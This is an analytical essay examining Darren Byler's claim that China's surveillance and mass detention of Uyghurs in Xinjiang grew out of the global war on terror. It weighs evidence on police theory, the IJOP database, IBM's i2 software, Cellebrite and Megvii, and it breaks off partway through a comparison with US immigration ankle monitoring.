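# Darren Byler on Xinjiang surveillance as part of the global war on terror

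## Byler's claim and the policing system in Xinjiang

Darren Byler, an anthropologist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, studies the surveillance and detention of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, a region of northwest China. The Uyghurs, a Turkic-speaking and mostly Muslim people of around 12 million, are its largest native group. By 2017 the authorities there were assessing the entire Muslim adult population for signs of extremism and sending people they judged untrustworthy to "re-education" camps. Byler argues that the police system behind the camps is part of the global war on terror, the counterterrorism effort the United States launched after the 11 September 2001 attacks. He says that Chinese police took ideas and equipment from abroad, and that police elsewhere use similar tools against minorities and migrants. He also says that no other state has used such tools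 the way China has in Xinjiang.

Byler began his doctorate at the University of Washington in 2011 and finished it in 2018, according to his curriculum vitae (2019), so his research covers the years in which the policing system grew. His dissertation became the book *Terror Capitalism*. *AI Concerns for Personal Freedoms and Government Misuse*, his 2023 slides for New Mexico legislators, lists his evidence: 26 months of fieldwork in Xinjiang and Kazakhstan, and interviews with 15 former detainees, about 50 relatives of detainees and 15 people who had worked in camps, prisons or surveillance. He also had thousands of public documents and hundreds of thousands of internal police files from the contractor Landasoft, part of a leak from the police in Ürümchi, the regional capital. This is broad evidence for such a closed place, but the interviews probably overrepresent Kazakhs and people with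 foreign ties compared with the camp population, because most people who were free to talk had left Xinjiang, many of them for Kazakhstan. The last visit to Xinjiang that Byler describes was in 2018.

### From settlement to mass detention

When the People's Republic was founded in 1949, Uyghurs made up roughly three quarters of Xinjiang's population and Han, China's majority ethnic group, about 6 per cent. Uyghurs are now less than half and Han more than 40 per cent. In *From Xinjiang to Mississippi*, Byler (2021) puts the turning point for the Uyghur south in the 1990s. Earlier settlers had mostly gone to military farm colonies in the north. Then state-controlled companies came for the region's oil and gas, commercial cotton and tomato farming grew, and living costs rose while employers largely shut Uyghurs out of the new jobs.

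Protests, police violence and rioting broke out in Ürümchi in 2009. The authorities responded with "hard-strike" campaigns, during which several thousand Uyghurs disappeared. Land seizures in the south also increased. After smartphones arrived in 2011, many Uyghurs discussed Islam on WeChat, a messaging app that the state could not yet monitor well, and many became more observant.

In late 2013 and early 2014, Uyghur attackers used knives, vehicles and explosives against Han civilians in Beijing, Kunming and Ürümchi. Byler acknowledges the seriousness of these attacks but distinguishes them from the many other incidents that state media also called terrorism. Those were often protests that turned violent, in which police gunfire killed or injured mostly Uyghurs. In May 2014, regional leaders declared the People's War on Terror. At first, authorities sent only religious leaders to the camps.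 In February 2017, the region's Communist Party secretary, Chen Quanguo, told officials to round up everyone "who should be rounded up", and the campaign turned into mass detention.

Byler usually gives an upper estimate of 1.5 million people detained, though in a January 2020 essay he gave 1.8 million. Chinese officials described the camps as vocational training, and in early 2019 the regional governor said that everyone in them had "graduated". Byler answered that claim with satellite images in ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020). The images show what is probably a detention facility, built in 2019 in Shawan, a mostly Han county with no history of violence. An architect estimated that it could hold between 7,000 and 20,000 people, or 15 to 40 per cent of the county's Muslim adults.

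### How police flagged a person

Police first had to be able to recognise everybody. In New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of “Re-education” Technologies in Northwest China*, Byler describes how officials ordered residents to police stations and clinics to give blood, fingerprints, iris and face scans and a voice recording. A village leader told one Kazakh woman that anyone who refused would go to a camp. The data went into a file linked to a new identity card, and by the end of 2017 Uyghurs and Kazakhs could not enter a bank or shopping mall without a machine comparing their face with their card. Guards often let Han people through without a scan, while the Kazakh woman counted more than ten scans on an average day.

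Byler's account of the phone checks draws on Baimurat, a Kazakh who worked as a police contractor in the small town of Qitai and then fled to Kazakhstan. Baimurat gave a long interview that was posted online, and Byler confirmed details of it through an intermediary. From about mid-2017, Baimurat and his colleagues stopped pedestrians and drivers and plugged their phones into a device that searched for up to 53,000 markers of Islamic or political activity. By scanning a person's phone and card, they could learn whether the person had worn a veil, installed WhatsApp or travelled to Kazakhstan. They reported anything that looked suspicious to their superiors.

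An official list of 75 signs of religious extremism largely determined what counted as suspicious. The signs included praying at home, regularly attending a mosque, fasting, abstaining from alcohol, having a beard before age 55, studying Arabic, and having WhatsApp or a virtual private network (VPN), which can bypass China's internet blocks. In the spring of 2017, state workers also began ranking Turkic Muslims on a shorter set of criteria, which included being Uyghur, praying daily, having a passport, being unemployed, and being between 15 and 55 years old.

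These results went into the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police database that combines personal data from across the region, including bank records, GPS tracks, and readings from number-plate and face-recognition cameras. TechCentral reported that Human Rights Watch studied the police's mobile app in 2019 and found that it also drew on electricity use and personal relationships. Authorities combined the platform's records with interrogations to decide who was "unsafe". In an interview with the anthropologist Xiao Ke, *Darren Byler on his book, Terror Capitalism*, Byler said that having any religious files on a phone could lead to questioning and probably detention. Five, ten, twenty or more items, depending on their category, would probably bring a terrorism prosecution, he said, because police read the quantity as intent to distribute.

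Vera Zhou experienced much of this. She was a student at the University of Washington, where Byler taught, and in 2017 she flew home to Kuytun in northern Xinjiang to see her boyfriend. In *In the Camps*, a later book, Byler writes that she was not religious and thought that having a Han father and boyfriend would protect her. But her identity card listed her as Hui, a Chinese Muslim group, and a new internet security law had taken effect across Xinjiang at the start of that year. She had used a VPN to reach her university's websites, and MyNorthwest, a Seattle news site, reported that she was handing in homework. After police noticed, they called her boyfriend as the couple came home from a film and asked him to bring her to the station, then handcuffed her in a van out of his sight.

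Police held her for several months, without formal legal proceedings, in a cell with 11 other Muslim women. Some of the women had used WhatsApp or registered several SIM cards to one identity card. She sang "red songs", chanted rules and wrote "thought reports". Police then released her on a form of probation inside her home town, where she tutored a police officer's children without pay. She returned to Seattle in September 2019.

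Byler has published two versions of what happened when she strayed out of bounds during that probation. In *Do Coercive Reeducation Technologies Actually Work?* (2020), where he calls her Anni, an officer taps her on the shoulder in the street, and she sees her face on a monitor in a yellow square, while the other pedestrians are in green ones. In the ChinaFile account, she puts her card on a scanner at a mall and an alarm sounds. The system may have caught her twice, or Byler may have altered details in the earlier essay to protect her. The difference matters because picking a face out of a crowd is much harder than matching a face to a card. Byler also does not attribute the original VPN flag to the IJOP. He writes only that police used "digital surveillance tools". In both versions, officials assessed the alert themselves and let her go with a warning.

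Others fared worse for the same act or for less. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghur university student serving 13-year sentence for using VPN* is about a computer science student in Ürümchi. The broadcaster noted that many Chinese citizens use VPNs and that police rarely arrest them for it. The Christian campaign group ChinaAid, citing leaked police records, says police detained the scholar Feng Siyu over "foreign obscure software" that had come pre-installed on her phone.

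### How automatic the system was

In the New Lines article, Byler concedes that workers entered much of the IJOP's data by hand or through targeted phone scans, and that it is unclear how the authorities use all of it. He cites James Leibold, a scholar of Chinese policy in Xinjiang, who thinks there is probably a significant gap between what vendors advertised and what the systems could do. Byler is more careful than activists, who sometimes describe the system as running by itself. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), for example, states that the tools flag people "often without any human decision-maker involved".

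The purchasing documents from Shawan support Leibold's account. The county's 2017 plan called for 4,791 networked cameras. Only 70 of these were to recognise faces, many of them at places such as mosques and stations, and technicians would set the matching threshold by hand. In 2019 Shawan's police still wrote of needing to "debug" the system so that checkpoints could identify all legal residents without manual checks. Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed some 76,000 procurement notices for ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) and likewise found that coordination among China's cameras was "partial at best".

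Police bureaus across Xinjiang hired about 90,000 contractors at the beginning of 2017, who filled gaps in the automated system and were also monitored by cameras. Baimurat said that his superiors punished anyone who missed an alert, and that anyone who quit would be sent to the camps. Byler's argument does not depend on the machines being accurate, because frequent checks made people change their behaviour whether or not anyone analysed the data, and police treated a hit as proof. He calls the use of a VPN for homework a false positive that officers still took as a sign of terrorist guilt. His argument seems right as far as the evidence goes, and it means that the system's errors did little to make it less harsh.

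More recent evidence comes from government contracts. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a September report for the Washington research group C4ADS, studied government purchasing in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The study covered 346,298 records, including 112,077 from Xinjiang between September 2020 and April 2025, according to Tatlow and Feng (2026) in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*. C4ADS searched them for 165 Chinese surveillance terms and flagged any contract containing at least two. It flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which listed a police bureau as the buyer, according to Introvigne (2026) in *The Paper Trail of Repression*.

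So police are still buying, and Kondi found them acquiring biometric equipment that uses AI, mostly through domestic distributors. At most about one Xinjiang record in 300 met the test. The count of 368 is a minimum, because C4ADS warns that the most sensitive contracts may never appear online. Kondi calls police bureaus the primary buyers across the four regions, but in Xinjiang they account for only 15 per cent of the flagged contracts, though they could still be the largest single kind of buyer. The contracts also do not show whether the equipment works or whom police use it on.

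Some of the buyers are schools. In an earlier report on Xinjiang's data centres, C4ADS (2026) describes a 2024 contract for tracking students' movements, meals and curfew compliance in real time at a vocational school. Many of the camps have closed, according to Financial Times reporting cited by the Uyghur Human Rights Project in *The Uyghur Reader*, but researchers warn that surveillance and forced labour continue.

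### Terror capitalism and the two halves of the thesis

Byler calls the economy around this system "terror capitalism". Once the state labels a group as terrorists, its members lose ordinary legal protections, and companies and officials can take things from them that they could not take from other citizens. The term is closest to Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism", but Byler is concerned with people who never had the chance to consent.

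Terror capitalism produces data and unfree labour. Technology firms under state contract collected data on the faces, irises, voices and digital histories of some 15 million Muslims, and used it to develop tools they could sell elsewhere. Byler calls the checkpoints, phone searches and cameras a "digital enclosure" because they hold people in place. Factories could then use workers who were unable to leave or bargain. Some came straight from the camps, while others were farmers or relatives of detainees who knew that refusing an assigned job could count as a sign of extremism. One glove manufacturer, which had more than $6 million in sales in 2018, cut its interned workers' pay to 300 yuan (about $50) a month.

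The "capitalism" in the name is open to question. Factory owners moved to Xinjiang for cheap labour, rent-free buildings and training payments, and because local governments in the east pressured them to. This could equally be a security campaign that the state paid businesses to join. Byler's definition allows for this because it includes state power as a gain alongside profit, but it leaves open which of the two drove the other.

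Byler put his larger thesis most plainly to Ke, saying that Chinese policing and anti-Muslim racism differ from their counterparts elsewhere "not in kind but in scale and intensity". He also called Xinjiang "unprecedented" in its specifics, because it is the only place where a post-Maoist state has combined a mass campaign of thought reform with automated surveillance in a colonised region. The two claims are compatible if the first is about police methods and the second is about the project those methods serve, but they conflict if thought reform changes the methods themselves.

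Byler has not worded this point consistently. In his *Handout on AI Concerns for Personal Freedoms and Government Misuse*, for the same New Mexico legislators, he wrote that the logic of the Chinese system is "different in kind but not in type" from that used in many other places. Read literally, this reverses the first half of the thesis. It is probably a slip, since he adds that deliberate abuse of surveillance technology is "not significantly different" from its misuse by democracies. He does make one substantive change in the handout, naming legal safeguards as the primary difference, whereas in the interview he named scale and intensity.

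Millward and Peterson (2020) write that the Communist Party "co-opted" the war-on-terror framing to portray all Uyghur resistance as terrorism. Byler's claim is harder to defend because he says Beijing borrowed methods as well as a justification. He told Ke that he distrusts shallow comparisons between places, and named two kinds of evidence that could support this one: Chinese police citing foreign strategy in their own words, and specific technologies that Chinese firms bought abroad and then rebuilt.

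## How Chinese police theorists adapted American, Israeli and British counterterrorism

Byler bases his case that Chinese police borrowed ideas from abroad largely on what their own theorists published. He collected the texts in *Preventative Policing as Community Detention in Northwest China* (2019), an essay he updated for a 2022 book as *Imprisoning the open air*. The theorists drew on foreign counterinsurgency (COIN) and Countering Violent Extremism (CVE). COIN is military doctrine for fighting an enemy who lives among civilians, and the United States rewrote its version during the Iraq war. CVE is a civilian effort to detect signs of radicalisation, mainly among Muslims, before anyone has committed a crime. Kundnani and Hayes, in *The globalisation of Countering Violent Extremism policies*, trace CVE to the Netherlands and Britain in the early 2000s. Other states copied it, and within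 a decade the European Union and the United Nations had adopted it too.

### Counterinsurgency in Iraq and in Xinjiang

Byler describes American COIN as having three parts. The first is gathering intelligence on the whole population, because commanders believed that insurgents were hiding among neutral civilians. The US military's "human terrain system", which had 27 teams at its height, sent social scientists and specialists in Islam and local languages into Iraqi and Afghan homes to record people's relationships and beliefs for a database. In Xinjiang, the IJOP and the compulsory biometric checks did part of this work, but the outsiders who moved into Uyghur villages most closely resembled the human terrain teams. In a later essay, *Digital Turban-Head*, Byler writes that the state coerced more than a million "volunteers" into moving there.

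The second part is breaking up insurgent networks by removing people from them. By 2008 Camp Bucca, the largest American camp in Iraq, held as many as 18,000 detainees. In theory the Americans were detaining leaders, though most of these detainees probably weren't. The equivalent in Xinjiang was the mass detention of 2017, which was far less selective. The Shawan facility alone may have had room for about as many people as Camp Bucca.

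The last part of COIN is winning over everyone else with aid, infrastructure and job training, so that they accept the new government. Xinjiang's officials also provided job training, in camps and in factories that people could not safely refuse. In the name of poverty relief, they sent Party workers into village homes under programmes called "Visit, Benefit, Gather" and "Bonding as Relatives". *The Evolution of China's 'Preventive Counterterrorism' in Xinjiang*, by Michael Clarke and Stefanie Kam for the New Lines Institute, describes these programmes and quotes an August 2019 government white paper whose stated principle, "striking the minority in isolation and uniting and educating the majority", could also summarise COIN.

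Still, any government that wants to control a population it distrusts will probably collect information, lock people up and offer rewards. The texts matter because the similarity alone does not show that China learned these methods from the Americans.

### From Petraeus to *Policing Terrorism*

The earliest evidence is an article published in February 2007 by Xinhua, the state news agency, in which Yang Qingchuan asked whether General David Petraeus could save the war in Iraq. The US military's new counterinsurgency (COIN) manual was known as the "Petraeus Doctrine", and Byler takes the article as a sign that people in China had noticed a change in American strategy. This evidence is thin, since journalists in many countries were asking about Petraeus that year.

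An article by Lu Peng and Cao Xuefei in the first 2014 issue of a police university journal is much better evidence. It was only three pages long, but its title stated that Israel's anti-terrorism strategy held lessons for Xinjiang. Cao later joined a state-funded project on community policing against terrorism "with Chinese characteristics", while still a doctoral student at Charles Sturt University in Australia. Such projects took shape within a year of the Beijing and Kunming attacks, which Byler thinks did much to move these ideas from academic reading into policy. He calls Lu and Cao's article influential but does not say whom it influenced.

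Cao and another colleague, Li Yongtao, then translated *Policing Terrorism* by David Lowe, whom Byler describes as a CVE expert. Lowe had studied how Islamic State affiliates recruited people in Britain, and stressed gathering intelligence through surveillance and community informants. According to Byler, the translation won an award and gave Chinese theorists an "empirical basis" for expanding anti-terrorism work. But it came out in 2017, the year the mass detentions began, so the published book cannot have had much influence on their planning and is at most evidence of what Cao and his colleagues had been reading.

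### Three kinds of prevention and the case of Gulbahar Jelilova

In a 2016 article in the journal of the People's Public Security University, Ji Yantao and Yin Wei argued that police should stop terrorism before it happened instead of relying on "passive reaction". Byler counted 58 uses of the word "prevention" in 12 pages, although the bibliography of the 2019 version lists the article as only eight pages long. Ji and Yin wanted prevention to supplement the harsh "Strike Hard" campaigns, not replace them. They also conceded that terrorism had social causes, including education and the economy, and that more police would not necessarily reduce it. Byler objects that they left out police brutality and colonisation, which he thinks advocates of countering violent extremism (CVE) elsewhere also leave out.

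Gulbahar Jelilova's detention is an example of prevention in practice. She is a Uyghur trader and a citizen of Kazakhstan by birth. In about May 2017 her business partner's daughter phoned her in Almaty and said that the partner was in hospital and Jelilova would have to come to Ürümchi to collect their goods. Jelilova had heard about the detentions and was suspicious, but she knew her partner had a heart condition. Police knocked on her door at eight in the morning after she arrived. They found nothing on her phone, then showed her a picture of the partner, whom they had already detained. By Jelilova's account, they had found her number in the partner's phone and pressured the daughter to call. They accused Jelilova of sending 17,000 yuan to Turkey.

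Ji and Yin called such an arrest "strike prevention", meaning pre-emptive action against "key high-risk populations". Uyghurs who had lived in Muslim-majority countries were an obvious target, especially if police could link them to other suspects. Jelilova met both criteria, although the police were looking for "returning" terrorists and she was not a returnee.

"Controlled prevention" follows arrest and applies to people in custody whom police cannot tie to any terrorist plan. Police keep holding them to make a crime less likely and to remove "unfavourable" behaviour and thinking. Jelilova was held this way for a year, three months and ten days, in a 14-square-metre cell with more than 30 other women. They took turns sleeping because there was no room for all of them to stretch out, and the lights never went off. She spoke no Chinese but learned to say "thank you" and "here" and to sing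 the national anthem, and every day she watched political speeches on a screen. Her interrogators showed her a new Chinese identity card, made her memorise its 18-digit number and told her that she was now a Chinese citizen and should confess.

Under "protective prevention", police gather intelligence on the rest of the population and step in where they think terrorist ideas are spreading. Byler says Jelilova entered this stage on her release. She seems a poor example, because he also thinks she would still be in detention without her Kazakhstani citizenship, and by 2018 she was telling her story to a Uyghur television channel in Turkey. The people who stayed in Ürümchi, under the checkpoints and the neighbourhood watch, are a better example.

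### The Xinjiang Mode

In November 2016 Wang Ding and Shan Dan, two theorists at a police academy in Xinjiang, named the local version of counterterrorism the "Xinjiang Mode". In Byler's reading, it combines a "war mode", which is the US Army's intelligence on whole populations, with a "criminal mode" that attacks extremist religious ideology as the root of terrorism. A "governance mode" then restores a "normal" social order. Wang and Shan wrote that the most distinctive aspect of the Xinjiang Mode was the "deep fusion" of Chinese culture in Xinjiang. They thought the region needed this because Han people had not yet fully settled there, the locals were poorly integrated into the market, and their religion had "no culture". They also wanted people with Chinese culture to hold the leading positions in public opinion and the media, which Byler takes to mean replacing Uyghur cultural leaders.

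Clarke and Kam read Wang and Shan's article differently from Byler. They agree that the war model is American, but they translate the second component as a "public security model", call it China's own, and place the anti-terrorism intelligence system there. The China Story's *‘Round the Clock, Three Dimensional Control’* gives the same reading, in wording so close to theirs that it hardly counts as a second opinion. On Byler's reading, Wang and Shan credited the US Army with surveillance of the whole population. If Clarke and Kam are right, that surveillance belongs to the Chinese model, and it is hard to say what the Americans contributed beyond the idea of treating terrorism as a war. Wang and Shan may have put intelligence under both headings. On either reading, they named the American military as a source but did not get forced assimilation from it.

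### Where Byler sees a difference

Byler thinks policing in Xinjiang differed from the American war in Iraq in both its targets and its aims. Xinjiang has no organised, armed insurgency, so police were using wartime methods on people he calls "pre-terrorists". The United States wanted to install and legitimise a new government in Iraq, whereas the Chinese state already ran every institution in Xinjiang. Byler thinks it wanted to take land from Uyghurs and Kazakhs and break down their language, faith and family ties, as settler colonies have done elsewhere. Thought reform in the camps, which he traces to China's Maoist past, served that purpose.

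He also says that the Chinese government treats nearly all Turkic Islamic practice as a symptom of mental illness, to be cured with psychiatric treatment, language lessons, indoctrination and factory work. The illness metaphor is not unique to China. Byler cites Kundnani and Hayes, who say that people in Britain picture extremism as a virus, and Brophy (2019), in *Good and bad Muslims in Xinjiang*, quotes the Australian politician Pauline Hanson calling Islam itself a disease. Xinjiang is unusual because the state acted on the metaphor on such a large scale, and against practices as ordinary as going to a mosque.

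China's use of neighbourhood informants also differs from Western practice, mainly in its coercion. Byler calls it a "striking departure" that Ji and Yin wanted to run all intelligence through the lowest units of Party-led policing, called *shequ* in towns and brigades in villages, where volunteers have a weekly quota of reports. But CVE programmes in Europe and North America also ask teachers, employers and relatives to assess the people around them, and Lowe recommended community informants. Ji and Yin went further, writing that "the people" must be pressured to report on their neighbours. In *Digital Turban-Head*, a Uyghur former police officer told Byler that police paid informants or threatened their families, and made arrests even though they knew many of the tips were false. If four or five people met at a funeral and an informant called it an illegal religious gathering, police arrested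 everyone and labelled the host the ringleader.

### What caused the detentions

The texts show that Chinese police theorists read foreign doctrine and recommended parts of it for Xinjiang, but not that the officials who ordered the detentions acted on this advice. Byler cites no order, speech or training manual that draws on these articles. He writes that much of what the theorists had advocated was in operation by mid-2017, but that sequence doesn't show that their advice was the cause. Wang and Shan published just three months before Chen Quanguo told officials to round people up, and in October 2016 a local news site was already reporting on 949 new neighbourhood police stations for Ürümchi. Wang and Shan may have been supplying a theory for a policy that was already under way.

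Greitens, Lee and Yazici argue instead, in *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression*, that the change of strategy in early 2017 was probably a response to fear. Chinese leaders had come to believe that Uyghurs were getting involved with Islamic militants in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and that this made China more vulnerable to terrorism at home. This explains the timing, which ten years of articles cannot. It also fits Jelilova's case, because her interrogators were looking for returning terrorists and asked about money sent to Turkey. It doesn't explain as well why officials counted praying daily or being unemployed against people who had never left Xinjiang. CVE theory helps there, because it treats visible piety as an early stage of violence. Fear of militants abroad may have set off the campaign, and police may have used CVE theory to decide whom to look for.

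Accounts that stress Party tradition are a bigger problem for Byler. Chen was Party secretary in Tibet from 2011 to 2016. According to The China Story, he divided towns there into grids and gave them "convenience" police stations connected to cameras and databases. He then brought the system to Xinjiang. Brookings (2019) notes similar levels of control in other parts of China where the Party has felt threatened by separatists. Most Tibetans are Buddhists, so fear of Muslim terrorists cannot explain what Chen built there. Clarke and Kam see war-on-terror ideas combined in Xinjiang with Leninist "social management" and the "mass line", a Maoist way of mobilising people through local Party workers.

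Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Byler's own history of Chinese policing in *Digital Turban-Head*. Until 1989, he writes, neighbourhood committees attached to workplaces kept public order by watching people, and the state could send people outside these units to camps for thought reform and hard labour. So the Party knew how to run informants and re-education camps long before Petraeus's ideas reached China.

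Sources independent of Byler also give evidence of foreign borrowing. Human Rights Watch, drawing on a 2018 work by the China analyst Edward Schwarck, credits Britain with pioneering the idea that intelligence should guide all police decisions, and says this inspired China's turn to "intelligence-led policing". But that turn was national and began too early for the Xinjiang campaign to explain it. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, dates the police ministry's push for information technology to the early 2000s and compares it to the Chinese army's modernisation in the 1990s. According to Schwarck's *Behind the Golden Shield* (2017), China's security chief was by then briefing top leaders on using AI to predict threats to social order. This evidence supports Byler's claim that Chinese police learned from Western ones. It gives weaker support to his claim about the war on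 terror, because intelligence-led policing applies to police work in general.

### How the terrorist label travelled

Byler has a partial answer to the argument from Party tradition. His account already includes Maoist roots, since he describes the system as foreign counterinsurgency adapted to "Chinese characteristics". Party tradition also does not explain why the state came to treat signs of Muslim piety as evidence of danger. In *Digital Turban-Head* he writes that before 2001 officials had classed Uyghurs as "counterrevolutionary" or "separatist" because Uyghurs had once claimed a state of their own, East Turkestan. Those accusations were political, but after 2001 officials could use a new and internationally acceptable label, terrorist, and in the 2010s they came to treat beards and head coverings as evidence for it.

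He calls this "racial learning", Shanshan Lan's term for how Chinese and African workers in China learn what race means from ideas that began in Europe and North America. His first example is a taxi driver in Ürümchi in 2010, who nodded at a Uyghur pedestrian, asked what Byler thought of "our turban-heads", and then asked about the American war in Iraq. The former police officer, whose account is stronger evidence than this one conversation, said that police were supposed to call Uyghur suspects "terrorists", although the vast majority of the groups they found were not terrorists. He said some had committed other crimes, while others had committed none but had nobody to defend them. Byler also found that about 80 per cent of police reports in Ürümchi focused on Muslims, who were less than 20 per cent of the city's population.

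The United States helped spread the label in 2002, when the Bush administration put the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a group that China blamed for violence in Xinjiang, on a State Department terrorist list and helped get it onto a United Nations list. Clarke and Kam argue that this let China deflect criticism for nearly two decades. The United States removed the group from its own list in October 2020.

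Brophy, on whom Byler relies for much of this, thinks that China and the West share ideas about extremism as well as a label. China's lists of warning signs remind him of Channel, a British CVE programme, and of the New York police's surveillance of Muslims. He borrows Kundnani's distinction between a conservative hostility to all Islam and a liberal kind that sorts Muslims into good and bad and offers to reform the bad ones. Official Chinese rhetoric, he says, is almost entirely liberal in this sense. A Chinese state television film from 2019 cited French and British de-radicalisation centres as precedents for the camps, though a film that late is better evidence of how China defended the policy than of where the policy came from. Brophy worries about that defence because Chinese experts say that Western programmes fail by targeting too few people, and a critic who accepts that extremist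 ideas cause terrorism can then object only to the scale of what China did. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask China to comply with "international norms" on extremism instead of challenging the norms themselves.

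## American technology and policing compared with Xinjiang

Byler argues that policing in Xinjiang is materially linked to policing in the United States and works in a similar way. He says that Chinese contractors built police tools out of American and Israeli ones, and that police in both countries use such tools against people with few rights. Either claim could be true without the other, since two police forces can use the same software very differently or behave alike with no equipment in common.

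### Landasoft, Palantir and IBM

Landasoft, the Shanghai company whose leaked police files Byler studied, makes software that combines records on people and looks for connections among them. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), its chief executive said that it wanted to be the "Chinese version of Palantir", an American company that sells similar software to police and intelligence agencies. In his New Mexico handout, Byler uses the remark as evidence that Chinese firms built Xinjiang's system with American tools in mind. The remark shows that Landasoft admired Palantir, but not that it had any of Palantir's code, and Byler does not say that it did. He also notes that Landasoft used open-source software from Oracle, a Texas company, but this is also a weak connection because anyone can download that software.

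Much stronger evidence about IBM appeared in September 2025. The Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) found that IBM bought i2, a program police use to analyse surveillance data, in 2011 and licensed Landasoft to sell it to Chinese police. Landasoft then made its own version. "The platform is developed based on i2," one of its project managers wrote in an email. Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in the autumn of 2015. The email is one of more than 20,000 that were leaked. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025) explains that the freelance journalist Yael Grauer obtained them from an intermediary, and that reporters checked phone numbers and other details against public information.

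IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of any i2 sale to Xinjiang's police. This is consistent with the main point of the emails, since Landasoft could have copied the program without IBM selling anything in Xinjiang.

It is less clear how much of the IJOP, the region-wide police database, came from i2. Kang writes that Landasoft's software powered it, but Human Rights Watch's *How Mass Surveillance Works* names a state company, China Electronics Technology Group, as the developer. Both could be right if the state company ran the project and used Landasoft's program for the analysis. However, in 2023 Human Rights Watch still considered the relationships among Xinjiang's police systems unclear.

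American companies also sold the idea of prediction. Three engineers who worked for the regional government at the time told Kang that after the 2009 riots in Ürümchi, officials decided that police had missed the warning signs and began to connect data from banks, railways and phone companies. In an August 2009 pamphlet, IBM cited the riots and promised officials that they could "prevent problems before they happen". The pamphlet appeared five years before the article on Israel's strategy that Byler treats as influential, so it is better evidence of early foreign influence than most of the police journals. But the engineers' account also suggests that officials already wanted the data and that companies competed to supply the means.

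### Phone searches and Cellebrite

Byler told Ke that the phone-search devices he had looked at most closely originally used software from Cellebrite, an Israeli company that makes tools for extracting data from phones. Chinese developers then adapted them to look for signs of Islam. Byler's slides name Meiya Pico, a Chinese digital forensics company, as one of these developers. He cites no contract, code or company statement in either place, so the link currently depends on his word.

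It also cannot account for every device. The devices that police in Ürümchi called "anti-terrorism swords" came from various manufacturers, according to The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China's Uyghur Minority* (2021).

Police in many countries copy data from phones, and Xinjiang's police differed from them more in what they looked for. Human Rights Watch examined a master list of about 50,000 files that Xinjiang's police considered violent or terrorist. The list identified each file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which lets software find exact copies. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, an app that police made residents install ran nearly 11 million searches on 1.2 million phones in Ürümchi and found matches on about 1,400 of them. Of the roughly 1,000 different files that matched, 57 per cent were common religious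 material, including readings from every chapter of the Quran, and 4 per cent called for violence. Chinese authorities decided to treat Quran readings as terrorist material, so even a proven link to Cellebrite would explain only how police got into the phones.

### From Seattle to Megvii

Byler's third link is Seattle. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that engineers there had partly trained some of Xinjiang's face-recognition systems on a University of Washington dataset. In the mid-2010s, he said, former co-founders of Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, became investors and executives at Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition firm. Megvii staffed a research wing near Microsoft's campus with University of Washington graduates. By 2017, the company was supplying police across China, including in Xinjiang.

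Careers and investments are fairly easy to trace, but it is much harder to show that a particular dataset or piece of research was used in a particular police camera. Byler does not name the dataset in the interview. It may be MegaFace, a public collection of more than four million face images that a company could use without partnering with the university. He concedes that without internal company information, researchers can only "make inferences" about how these firms develop products.

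Two reports on Megvii's work in Xinjiang have been corrected. In May 2019, Human Rights Watch reported that the police app for the IJOP used Megvii's technology to match faces. After Megvii complained, the group re-examined the app and found that the Megvii code in its log-in function was "inoperable" and had never been actively used, according to BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*. A correction to Byler's 2020 paper for the New Lines Institute says that SenseTime, not its rival Megvii, had openly admitted that its software was used in Xinjiang. A SenseTime spokesperson had said that the company received "some good feedback" there.

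A note in the same paper still attributes the point about the unused code to Megvii, which "now argues" it, although Human Rights Watch had confirmed it independently. Byler has other evidence against Megvii. One of its vice-presidents acknowledged sales to police bureaus across China, and Byler cites a 2017 Chinese news article for sales in Xinjiang. Megvii probably did work with police there, but the SenseTime case is better documented. Byler says that Microsoft alumni also founded SenseTime, so that part of the American connection still holds after the correction. The links to University of Washington graduates and the Seattle office no longer hold, because they are specific to Megvii.

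American chips are a more direct link to surveillance in Xinjiang than any of the above. Kang found that, until the United States imposed sanctions, Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to cameras used across the country, including in Xinjiang.

### Terror capitalism and surveillance capitalism

The claim that the systems work alike starts from Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism", her term for profiting from data on people's behaviour. Byler told Ke that he had developed "terror capitalism" independently and was surprised to find her describing similar things. As he sees it, the main difference is that Zuboff writes mostly about white, middle-class consumers in rich countries, while he studies what the same or similar tools do to racialised minorities.

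Consumers at least give what Byler calls "tacit" consent, and they have legal rights against the company and the state. Byler benefited from such protection in April 2018, when a police contractor stopped him at a checkpoint in Kashgar and remarked on his beard, one of the official signs of extremism. Police kept his passport for nearly an hour, looked him up in their system, photographed him beside a taxi's number plate and then sent him back to his hotel. They had taken his data as they would a Uyghur's, but his American passport protected him from the camps and the factories.

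In *Primo Levi, Camp Power, and Terror Capitalism*, an interview by Franceschini, Byler groups undocumented immigrants in the United States with Uyghurs as unprotected people. He says surveillance is "disconcerting but not dire" for "protected citizens" like himself, but determines how the unprotected live.

Commercial data can also be sorted in ways that would be useful to police. Human Rights Watch cites a 2017 Amnesty International finding that anyone could pay $138,380 for records of some 1.8 million American residents marked as Muslim. This supports Byler's view that the two kinds of capitalism overlap. But such a list would resemble the system in Xinjiang only if police were allowed to detain people for being on it.

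### Ankle monitors and the Mississippi raid

Byler's main American case comes from Carolina Sanchez Boe, an anthropologist he worked with for much of 2020. She studied asylum seekers whom Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had released from detention with GPS ankle monitors. ICE, which promotes the programme as an "alternative to detention", increasingly required people to also install a phone app and submit face scans. In many cases a private company, Behavioral Interventions Incorporated, supported the app.

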